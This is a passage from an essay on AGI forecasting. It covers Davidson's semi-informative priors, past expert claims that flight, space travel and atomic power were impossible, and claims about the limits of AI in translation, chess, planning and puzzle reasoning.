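Counting calendar years gives 1957 the same weight as 2025, although far more people with far better machines were working on the problem in 2025. If the early efforts were too small to succeed, they would have failed whether or not AGI is possible. In Bayes' rule, *q* would then be zero, and those failures should not have changed the probability that AGI is possible.

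Davidson reported that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11 per cent a year over two decades. If research effort had grown at that rate since 1956, the 34 years before 1990 would account for only about 4 per cent of the work done by 2020. Someone who counted each year of one researcher's work as a trial could then almost ignore everything before 1990.

He rejected that way of counting because it would mean that, as long as the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, the chance of success in the coming year would never fall, even after a thousand years of failure. He preferred to count each 1 per cent increase in all the research done so far as a trial. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, as is going from 100,000 to 101,000. This method suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI needs.

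To set the chance of success per trial, he compared AI with research in general. The number of researchers in the United States had grown by about 4.3 per cent a year since 1930, and he put growth in AI at 11 per cent. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 ordinary years of new attempts. With a first-year chance of 1/300, this raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 4 per cent to about 8. The probability rises because, with such a low starting chance, the extra past failures reduce it less than the extra future attempts increase it.

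Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was higher still, at 15 per cent, when he counted each 1 per cent increase in the computing power used for the largest system as a trial. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing power fell by a factor of about a hundred billion, while spending on the largest single system rose into the millions of dollars. The estimate relied on guesses about future prices and budgets, and on giving substantial weight to the idea that the real attempts had begun only recently.

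One possible starting date is around 2000, when, on his colleague's estimate of the brain's computing power, a billion dollars could first buy a comparable amount. If success was impossible before then, the record in 2026 holds 26 years of failure, not seventy. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of success in the next twenty years from 22 per cent to 43. With a first-year chance of 1/300, it raises it only from 5.1 to 5.8 per cent, because the excluded years had little effect on the estimate.

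A sceptic can also stretch the record the other way, and could argue that the failures began in 5000 BC because people have wanted to get out of work since the first societies. Counting every year since then equally would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 per cent, almost regardless of the chance assumed for the first year. But technology changed very slowly for most of that time. Davidson weighted the years by population, by economic growth and by technological progress, and on these measures all the years before 1956 counted for between 139 and 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 3 per cent, not far below the 4 per cent he got by starting in 1956.

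### Is the starting point arbitrary?

The forecast depends on a made-up number, the first-year chance. In the table, lowering it from 1/50 to 1/1000 cuts the twenty-year forecast from 14 per cent to under 2 per cent, if AGI is possible. Davidson largely accepted this criticism. He called his choices highly subjective, and after combining several ways of counting trials with a 10 per cent prior on impossibility, he gave about 8 per cent for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent. The uniform prior doesn't avoid this problem, because it also contains a made-up number, which is a worse choice.

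*Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that even readers who trust the mathematics have to search for them. Davidson's report, published three months later, lists its main inputs in the opening summary and comes with a tool that lets readers enter their own.

A harsher critic doubted that the central input means anything. In a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report, this reader said that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method "useless". The point about the first trial is fair, because nobody had a 1-in-300 chance of building AGI in 1957. But the forecast doesn't need such an event. In the report, Davidson answered a similar objection by starting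 from the spread of probability over the whole length of the project. A first-year chance of 1/300 is then another way to express a 25 per cent chance within a century, which is a judgement that people can at least argue about.

He also tested a version in which AGI needs several separate achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25 per cent, so lowering the probability in the early years raised it in later ones. The forecast for 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred.

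That version assumes nothing about how many achievements are still missing, and a sceptic may claim to know. If three unrelated problems all remained unsolved in 2020, Laplace's rule gives each about a 20 per cent chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance that all three are solved by then is 0.8 per cent. This is a much better use of failure than counting years, because the sceptic has to name the three problems and other people can check them. It still doesn't support "never", since the chance of solving all three by 2120 is 22 per cent. The low figure for 2036 also depends on the problems being unrelated. Davidson noted that, on this assumption, someone who had watched researchers solve 997 of a thousand such problems would learn nothing about the last three.

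Another worry is that the method would make almost anything look likely. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the work, suggested that the same prior should also fit mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had considered this worry and argued for a first-year chance below 1/100, because if scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies at once, a high chance for each would predict more revolutions than anyone should expect. For the philosopher's stone, he would use a lower starting chance, a much earlier starting date and a larger prior on impossibility. These adjustments are sensible, but they again rest on judgement. He suggested testing how well the method would have predicted the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but he had not done so.

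One of the three academics who reviewed the report objected to giving a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50 per cent probability of heads, although we know far more about the first. The reviewer preferred to use several probabilities, each with a weight, and suspected that the report had missed factors nobody had thought of. Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version, agreed that it probably left things out, and said that people should treat the results as one perspective among several.

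Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what machines can do. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Leaving out that evidence probably made his near-term estimates too high in 2021, because the best systems were plainly well short of AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

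By late 2026 the person in isolation would also have missed the Erdős disproof and the Riemann proof. Anyone who thinks those results bring AGI close has a reason to raise the 5 per cent estimate for the next twenty years, and anyone who can name several hard problems the results don't address has a reason to lower it. Neither reason depends on the number of years since 1956.

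## When experts called earlier technologies impossible

Naming an obstacle makes a sceptic's argument stronger than only counting years of failure, but many of the scientists who wrongly dismissed flying machines, space travel and atomic power did name one. Clarke (1962) collected their statements in *Hazards of Prophecy*, the opening chapters of *Profiles of the Future*, and concluded that elderly scientists who call something impossible are very probably wrong. However, some of these scientists claimed much less than people now remember.

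### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb was one of the best-known American astronomers of his time. In the autumn of 1903, after a trial of Samuel Langley's flying machine failed, he wrote an essay on the prospects for such machines, which he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He argued that nobody could combine "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" into a practicable machine that would carry people long distances through the air, and he thought he had shown this as completely as any physical fact could be shown.

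He meant the word "known" seriously. He thought people might fly if somebody discovered both a new force and a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or found a way to reverse gravity. He allowed that the twentieth century might reveal forces that would carry people between continents much faster than a bird. He wondered whether flight might prove as hopeless as squaring the circle, but he firmly claimed only that it was not yet feasible in 1903.

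Newcomb's main argument was geometric. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. A watchmaker might build a tiny machine that could carry a button around a room, but each larger version would be less able to support itself. Newcomb doubted that any machine big enough for a man could fly.

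The geometry is correct, but as Newcomb himself said, it applies only to machines of the same design. A wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed, so the doubled machine can carry the extra weight by flying about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb knew that speed helped, and wrote that a flat surface ten feet square would need to move at no more than a few hundred feet per second to hold up a man. But he couldn't see how anyone would land at that speed, because the machine would fall if it slowed down, and he thought any engine failure would be fatal.

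Glider pilots had already made much progress on this problem. Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand flights without an engine in Germany in the 1890s, before he died in a crash in 1896. A machine with large wings can fly slowly, and it can glide down if its engine stops. The Wright brothers' machine of December 1903 had about 510 square feet of wing, five times the area in Newcomb's example, and needed an airspeed of only about 30 miles an hour. They built it from wood, cloth and wire and drove it with a petrol engine. Engineers already had all of these when Newcomb wrote, so his claim was false even though he limited it to what was known.

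Newcomb also argued from past failures. He wrote that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some means their predecessors had never conceived of. But most earlier inventors had lacked a light enough engine, so their failures were little evidence of what someone with one could do.

He made a stronger argument two years earlier in a magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), where he attacked the popular reply "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." One of his examples was an expedition to Texas, paid for by Congress, to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Some scientists called the attempt absurd, and enthusiasts ridiculed them. The scientists were right, and explosives never became a way to make rain.

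### Bickerton's sum

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a professor and populariser of science, argued that nobody could send a projectile to the moon. Clarke quoted the argument in *Profiles of the Future*, and *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), a selection of passages from that book, includes it. Bickerton reasoned that a projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles per second to escape the Earth's gravity, and that at that speed each gram has an energy of motion equal to 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, which he called "our most violent explosive", yields less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that even with nothing to carry, the explosive has only a tenth of the energy it needs to escape.

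Bickerton's figures are right. Clarke pointed out that nitroglycerine was the wrong fuel, because a rocket needs energy rather than explosive force, and a mixture of kerosene and liquid oxygen holds more energy for its weight. But that mixture yields only about 2,300 calories per gram, less than a sixth of what Bickerton required, so the better fuel doesn't by itself answer his objection.

His more serious mistake was to assume that the fuel itself has to escape. A rocket can burn its fuel near the Earth and leave the exhaust behind, so only the payload needs the full 15,180 calories per gram. Clarke concluded that at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine would be necessary for each pound of payload. A rocket actually needs more than that, because the exhaust carries away energy and the fuel that burns first has to push the fuel that burns later. If *v* is the speed the rocket must gain and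 *u* is the speed of its exhaust, then:

mass at launch / mass after the fuel has burned = *e*^(*v*/*u*)

Suppose all of nitroglycerine's energy went into the motion of the exhaust. Energy grows with the square of speed, so *v*/*u* would be √(15,180/1,500), or about 3.18, and the mass ratio would be about 24. Each pound that escaped would need 23 pounds of fuel, before counting the weight of tanks or losses to gravity and air resistance. That is a lot of fuel, but no law of physics forbids it. In 1959 the Soviet Union's Lunik II used several hundred tons of fuel to send a half-ton payload to the moon.

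Bickerton relied on the conservation of energy, the law that rules out perpetual motion, but applied it to the wrong thing. Anyone could have found this mistake in 1926 without a new discovery, and the rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had already published work that would have helped.

### Bush and the long-range missile

Vannevar Bush had directed American scientific research during the Second World War. On 3 December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land exactly on a target such as a city was "impossible for many years". The German V-2 had a range of about 200 miles. In the testimony, which Arsov reproduces from Clarke, Bush said he didn't think anyone in the world knew how to build such a weapon and was confident that nobody would for a very long time.

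Bush's claim was about time, but he gave no date. In August 1957, less than twelve years later, the Soviet Union tested a missile that flew more than 3,000 miles. He was right if "many years" meant five and wrong if it meant thirty. He was probably right that nobody in 1945 knew how to build such a missile.

Bush's advice was worse than his forecast. He wished the American public would leave such missiles out of its thinking, but developing a missile or a defence against one takes years, so even someone who expected the weapon to take twelve years had good reason to start thinking about it. Bush had also assumed the missile would have to be very accurate. In the 1950s engineers built hydrogen bombs, which could destroy a city even if they landed some miles off target, so a less accurate missile became good enough.

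### What Rutherford called moonshine

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine, according to a report in The Times quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). The historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give a different version, in which he said this of anyone who hoped to do it "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". That qualification limits his claim to what was feasible in 1933, whereas the Times version seems to rule out atomic power for good.

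He was right about the method he was discussing. At his laboratory in Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used an electrical machine to fire protons at lithium. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for very small energies. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. Even at 20,000 electronvolts per proton, the experimenters would have used 2 trillion electronvolts to release 17 million, more than 100,000 times as much energy as they gained.

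Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, was annoyed by the report in The Times. According to MiGFlug's *Moonshine*, he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street. James Chadwick had identified the neutron at Cambridge the year before. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever one struck it, each reaction could set off two more without anyone supplying energy for every new projectile. After eighty doublings there would be more than 10^24 reactions, about one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

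Szilard did not know of an element that behaved this way, so he had not yet shown that atomic power was feasible, only that Rutherford's objection depended on how people produced the reactions. He kept the idea secret. Badash and colleagues think only Szilard seriously considered a chain reaction before the discovery of fission, although they quote the Russian physicist Lev Landau, who said in 1934 that a neutron reaction that released more neutrons would be enough. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found evidence that uranium nuclei were splitting. A team in Chicago started the first chain reaction in 1942, five years after Rutherford's death.

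Rutherford may not have believed what people took him to mean. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that he feared a terrible new weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone it for as long as possible. Some of Rutherford's other remarks suggest that he had this fear. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on the nucleus might someday matter to the country's defence.

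The evidence for deliberate concealment is weaker. Rutherford once told an old friend in private that he slept soundly because, if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. In a January 1936 lecture, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce enough of them cheaply. He is unlikely to have said this in public if he was trying to hide the route to atomic energy. Badash and colleagues explain the moonshine remark more simply, as irritation at wild speculation in the newspapers.

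### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke divided these mistakes into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. Clarke's examples were Newcomb and the critics of space travel. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and he does not admit that it might exist. Clarke's examples were Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never know anything about the chemical composition of the stars. Chemists of Comte's time studied substances they could handle, but within a few decades scientists learned to identify the elements in a star by splitting its light into colours and finding the pattern of lines that each element leaves.

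The distinction is useful because other people can catch only some of these mistakes when they are made. A reader in 1926 could have corrected Bickerton's reasoning, but checking Comte's in 1835 would not have revealed the lines in starlight.

Clarke's examples don't fit his two categories very well. He called the failure of nerve a kind of cowardice and said that Newcomb had lacked the courage to face the facts. But he also said that Newcomb did not understand the basic principles of aerodynamics, which would be ignorance. Newcomb admitted that vital facts might be undiscovered, and he would have been closer to the truth if he had thought less about antigravity and more about gliders. If Rutherford did limit his remark to present means and knowledge, he left room for a discovery like fission.

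Some breakthroughs have been anticipated, although Clarke also claimed that their nature makes this impossible. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that a heavy nucleus hit by a neutron might break into several large pieces, four years before Hahn and Strassmann found evidence that uranium did so. Several years before anyone found a reaction that would release atomic energy, Szilard and Landau described the kind that would.

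### Does Clarke's First Law hold?

Clarke summed up his view in what became his First Law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible.

He supported the law with a list of failures, which can't show how often such scientists are wrong. Suppose a collector finds thirty impossibility claims that turned out to be false. If scientists made forty impossibility claims in all, they were wrong 75 per cent of the time. If they made four thousand, they were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The collector's list is the same in both cases because it leaves out the claims that held up, which rarely make good stories.

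Some claims that a technology is impossible have held up for a long time. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built a working one since. In his essay on flight, Newcomb also warned against trying to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, because no known substance would withstand the pressure outside it. More than a century later nobody has flown such a balloon, but people quote only what he wrote about flying machines.

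A fair test would start with every impossibility claim in, say, one journal over ten years, with the researchers choosing the journal and the decade before they knew how the claims had turned out. Their count of failures might still be too low, because a claim that has stood for a century could fail next year. They would also have to decide what counts as calling something impossible. Comte and Bickerton plainly did so, but Newcomb wrote about known means, Bush about the next "many years", and Rutherford perhaps only about the methods of 1933.

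Clarke's law doesn't cover one of his favourite examples. In March 1936, *Nature* reviewed *Rockets through Space* by P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society. Cleator had reminded readers that experts once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. The reviewer, Richard van der Riet Woolley, replied that the analogy "may be misleading" and dismissed space travel as essentially impracticable. Woolley went on to become Astronomer Royal and called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite. But he was 29 when the review appeared, too young to count as elderly even by Clarke's joking definition.

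Although Woolley was wrong about space travel, he was right to reject the analogy with aeroplanes. The experts' mistake about aeroplanes was no more evidence that they were wrong about rockets than that they were wrong about perpetual motion. Cleator needed evidence about rockets, and his book provided some by describing the experiments of German and American pioneers. Nature's reviewer had been much more open-minded in 1924 about a book by the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth, and did not rule out that people might carry out Oberth's scheme before the human race became extinct.

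The other half of the law, about what scientists call possible, is fairly safe if "possible" means only that no law of physics forbids the thing, because no amount of waiting can refute such a claim. But if it means that people will actually build the thing, there are many counterexamples. In 1922 the British physicist Francis Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He may have been right about the energy, but a century later no ship runs on fusion.

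Clarke was in his fifties when he forecast, around 1970, that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. In the same article, he suggested that by then people could breed animals, perhaps from chimpanzees, clever and good-tempered enough to end the shortage of servants. He also expected homes to have a screen and keyboard for reading the news. Clarke could reply that *Profiles of the Future* dealt with what people could eventually do, not when they would do it. But then his law is little help to someone who wants to know whether a machine will exist in their lifetime.

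Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science-fiction writer, proposed a corollary in 1977. If the lay public rallies with great fervour and emotion to an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, then the scientists are probably right. This fits the Texas rainmakers but not the flying machine, since Newcomb thought that the desire to fly was inborn in the human race and that people could not be expected to give it up. Public enthusiasm for an idea shows what people want, which is weak evidence for or against its being physically possible.

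Clarke and Asimov both offered ways to judge an impossibility claim without examining the argument for it. Neither would have helped a reader of Newcomb's essay tell the aeroplane from the airless balloon, because the claims about both came from the same distinguished man of 68. The reader would have done better to ask what a designer could change. An aeroplane designer could use larger wings, a lighter engine or a higher speed. The designer of an airless balloon had far fewer options, because a simple round shell thin enough to float would buckle even if it were diamond.

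## What machines were said never to be able to do

Newcomb ruled out the aeroplane before there was one to examine, but people who say what a computer can't do usually have one at hand. They often give an example, such as a sentence it mistranslates or a puzzle it gets wrong, which anyone can try on a later machine. The claims people still quote are a biased sample, as Clarke's were, but most came with a reason, and both the claims and the reasons have been tested on later machines.

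### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation in 1951 and later became one of its severest critics. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a boy named John who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." Anyone who knows English sees that this pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program will enable an electronic computer" to work this out.

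A reader chooses the right meaning of "pen" because he knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Translation programs' dictionaries did not contain this fact, and the other words in the story don't supply it. Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", and that people also know endless facts that no encyclopedia could list. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People work out such facts when they need them. He allowed that a machine might do the same, but nobody had a serious plan for making it draw the right conclusions at the right moment.

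The word "imaginable" covers every program anyone could write. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bar-Hillel says only that high-quality automatic translation won't come in "the foreseeable future". His reasons support only this weaker claim, since they concern what researchers in 1960 knew how to do. He grew more pessimistic over the years. In 1954, according to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he gave up hope for literature and aimed at technical prose instead. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". In the same passage, though, he described the field as stuck unless there was "a radical change in the whole approach", and he didn't rule out such a change.

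In 2024 a leading language model still got the sentence wrong. In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) asked GPT-4 to translate the story into Italian, and it used *penna*, a writing pen, for "pen". Google Translate and DeepL used *recinto*, an enclosure for animals, which is at least big enough for a toy box. Farrell, a translator, did not think these programs had acquired any sense of size.

In *Language models imply world models* (2026), a blogger at The Universe of Discourse describes asking Claude what "pen" meant in Bar-Hillel's sentence. Claude answered that it was probably a playpen or an animal pen, because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel had thought no program could use that reason. But his example had been in print for 66 years, and the blogger suspected that the answer was in Claude's training data. So he made up a new question, "what suit was the king", and Claude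 interpreted it as being about playing cards. When he changed "suit" to "color" and said the question came from German, Claude explained that German card players call a suit *Farbe*, which means colour. It also accepted some readings that he thought ungrammatical. A single conversation is weak evidence, but new examples test Bar-Hillel's claim better than his famous one does.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs*, ran a larger test using a set of sentences that require common sense to translate correctly. On one part of the set, OpenAI's o1 scored 82.7 and the older GPT-4o scored 80.7. These scores are automatic ratings of the whole translation, so they don't measure how often either program picked the right meaning of an ambiguous word.

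Machines have come close to people in general translation. Human judges almost always gave the best programs in a 2024 competition between 90 and 100 points, according to Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*. *REBEAL* (2026), which uses errors marked by annotators to rank human reference translations alongside machine ones, concludes that the human versions are no longer the best. The organisers of WMT (2025), the annual conference that runs the competition, saw nearly human quality in everyday texts, at least between widely used languages. But they considered the consistent use of specialist terms in science, finance and law far from solved, and warned that even when most translations look perfect, a fluent one can still be seriously misleading.

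Bar-Hillel accepted that sentences like his might not occur once in a whole article, but argued that a human editor would still have to check the output as long as they occurred sometimes. Farrell's example shows why such checks can still be needed. The Italian distributors of *Monty Python's Life of Brian* called the film *Brian di Nazareth*. A competent translator would look the title up, but GPT-4 translated it wrongly each time Farrell tried. A program can now do what Bar-Hillel called unimaginable, but his advice to keep an editor still makes sense for some work.

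Bar-Hillel was also right that writing the encyclopedia by hand would be very hard. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent about forty years attempting roughly that with his Cyc project, and the blogger thinks most people still considered it hopeless when Lenat died in 2023. Language models acquire such knowledge, or something that does the same job, by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument dealt only with machines that were given the facts by people. He had mentioned machines that learn in 1952, but he thought that efforts to build them were still rudimentary.

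### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) mocked this prediction in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He pointed out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program that Simon and his colleagues wrote. He added that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess," though Simon's deadline was only two years away.

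In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. He protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, noted that "no program can" may mean either that no program now does or that no program possibly could. The word "still" in the sentence favours Dreyfus's reading, so it is unfair to him to quote it as a prediction.

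They could have quoted much bolder claims from the same report. Dreyfus thought that a good player first "zeroes in" on part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then "counts out" particular moves. He thought a program could only count out moves, and that in chess the possibilities multiply too fast for this to work. Papert suggested an average of 30 legal moves in a chess position and 7 in checkers. At those averages, there are about 729 million possible sequences of six moves in chess and 118,000 in checkers.

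A programmer could try to discard bad moves by rules of thumb, such as a definition of when a piece is in danger. Dreyfus replied that whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger. A simple definition would therefore make the program play crudely, and a full one would be circular. He thought that the limits of such programs would then be "a matter of principle". He accepted that a machine could in theory calculate the entire game, so his objection in principle applied only to programs that use rules of thumb, and the limits on full calculation were practical.

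His conclusion went further than this argument. He wrote that significant progress in complex games, ordinary language and recognising distorted patterns "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known prototype. He thought digital computers were already near their limit.

Papert said that Dreyfus had treated three separate claims as one: that machines have some limit, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was close. A limit may exist without mattering much. For example, neither computers nor people can draw a round square. Dreyfus's evidence for stagnation came mostly from early programs, and he had missed Greenblatt's chess program, which was about to beat him. If that program counted as significant progress, Papert argued, Dreyfus's theory had misjudged chess. If it did not, because it was no champion, then the limit Dreyfus called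 near might lie beyond what most people can do.

Papert was defending his own field, in an angry draft that he marked as not for distribution. But he also asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do, a question Dreyfus had ignored. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by counting out possible moves. It examined around 200 million positions a second.

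Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after Simon had predicted that a computer would be champion within ten. Dreyfus was therefore right to doubt the optimists of his day. He was probably also right that people don't play chess by checking millions of positions, but he wrongly supposed that a machine had to play as people do. Later programs also got better at picking out promising moves. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned which moves deserve attention by playing against itself. It examined tens of thousands of positions a second, while Stockfish, the program it beat, examined tens of millions.

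In the rest of his report, Dreyfus also concluded more than his arguments supported. He gave good reasons to doubt that programmers could write down rules for understanding language or recognising a face, but he applied his conclusion to every digital computer, whatever program it ran. The programs that now translate and recognise faces run on digital computers, but they learned these skills from examples.

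### Whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the most careful recent claim of this kind. He and his colleagues tested language models on Blocksworld, an old planning exercise. The program receives a description of some blocks on a table and a target arrangement, and must list the moves that lead from one to the other. The researchers can check every list automatically. They also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". The logic is the same, so a program that really works out the moves should do equally well on both.

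In tests the group published in 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than one in twenty of the disguised ones. The drop suggested that the model was mostly adapting plans from its training data. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". A model of this type writes its answer one small piece at a time and spends about the same amount of computation on each piece however hard the problem is, but some planning problems need a long search.

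The group said that language models cannot plan by themselves, not that no machine can plan. Ordinary planning programs had been solving Blocksworld problems for decades. The group recommended that a language model propose plans and a separate program check them.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Kambhampati's group tested it within weeks and reported the results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The model solved 97.8 per cent of the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, but only about 24 per cent of 110 problems with longer solutions. It correctly identified problems as unsolvable only 27 per cent of the time.

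The group put o1 in a new category, the large reasoning model, and left its claim about language models unchanged. The distinction has some basis, though it looks like a dodge. Kambhampati had objected that a model uses about the same amount of computation for each piece of text, however hard the problem is. That may be true of o1 as well, but o1 can use more computation on a harder question by writing many more pieces of text before it answers. Engineers had found a way around the weakness he identified. But o1 is still a language model that writes one piece of text after another. A manager who read "LLMs can't plan" in early 2024 and concluded that products built on such models would stay bad at Blocksworld was wrong before the end of the year.

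By late 2025 the gap had narrowed on harder tasks too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared several models with LAMA, an established planning program, on tasks from standard planning domains. GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA. All the models did worse when the researchers disguised the names in the tasks, although the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. These tasks differed from the group's own, but the remaining drop means that a problem's wording still affected how well the models planned.

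### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers at Apple made a similar complaint about the reasoning models themselves. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested them on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million.

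Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. The paper called this "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". Near that point, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had plenty of room left. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers told them the method. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always solved the five-disc tower but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

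The claim covered a handful of models from early 2025, and the paper offered no proof about later ones. But many critics of AI took it as proof that such models don't reason at all.

Accuracy can be expected to fall on long puzzles. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one wrong move spoils the answer. It will solve the five-disc tower 97 per cent of the time, the ten-disc tower 36 per cent and the fifteen-disc tower practically never. A person writing out the fifteen-disc tower's 32,767 moves by hand would probably slip as well. These compounding errors don't explain why a model would fail the much shorter river-crossing puzzle, or why it would write less when it needed to write more.

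*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with the Claude model as co-author, appeared within days. Lawsen later said that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points were sound. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three under the puzzle's rules. The full list of moves for the tallest towers was also too long for the models to output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write one.

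Neither point covers all the failures. The models were already failing at about ten discs, where the full list of 1,023 moves would have fitted easily. They also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which does have a solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). The models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they had to supply only a few moves at a time. Once the researchers left out the impossible river puzzles, the models solved some with more than a hundred pairs. Those puzzles must have used a boat that holds at least four. With such a boat, repeating one simple pattern takes any number of pairs across, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

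In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported solving the twenty-disc tower with all 1,048,575 moves correct. They used a small, cheap language model and called it separately for each move, following a method they supplied. The system took a vote among repeated answers to catch slips. A machine built from language models can therefore carry out a very long procedure without error, but the result doesn't show that a single model can choose the procedure and keep to it, which was closer to what the Apple researchers had tested.

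### The ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test meant to be hard to pass by memorisation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a system's skill at a task shows little about its intelligence if it has had unlimited practice, and that a better sign is how efficiently a person or machine learns a task they have never seen. Each problem in his test, ARC, shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to guess the rule behind the change, which is different for each problem, and apply it to another grid.

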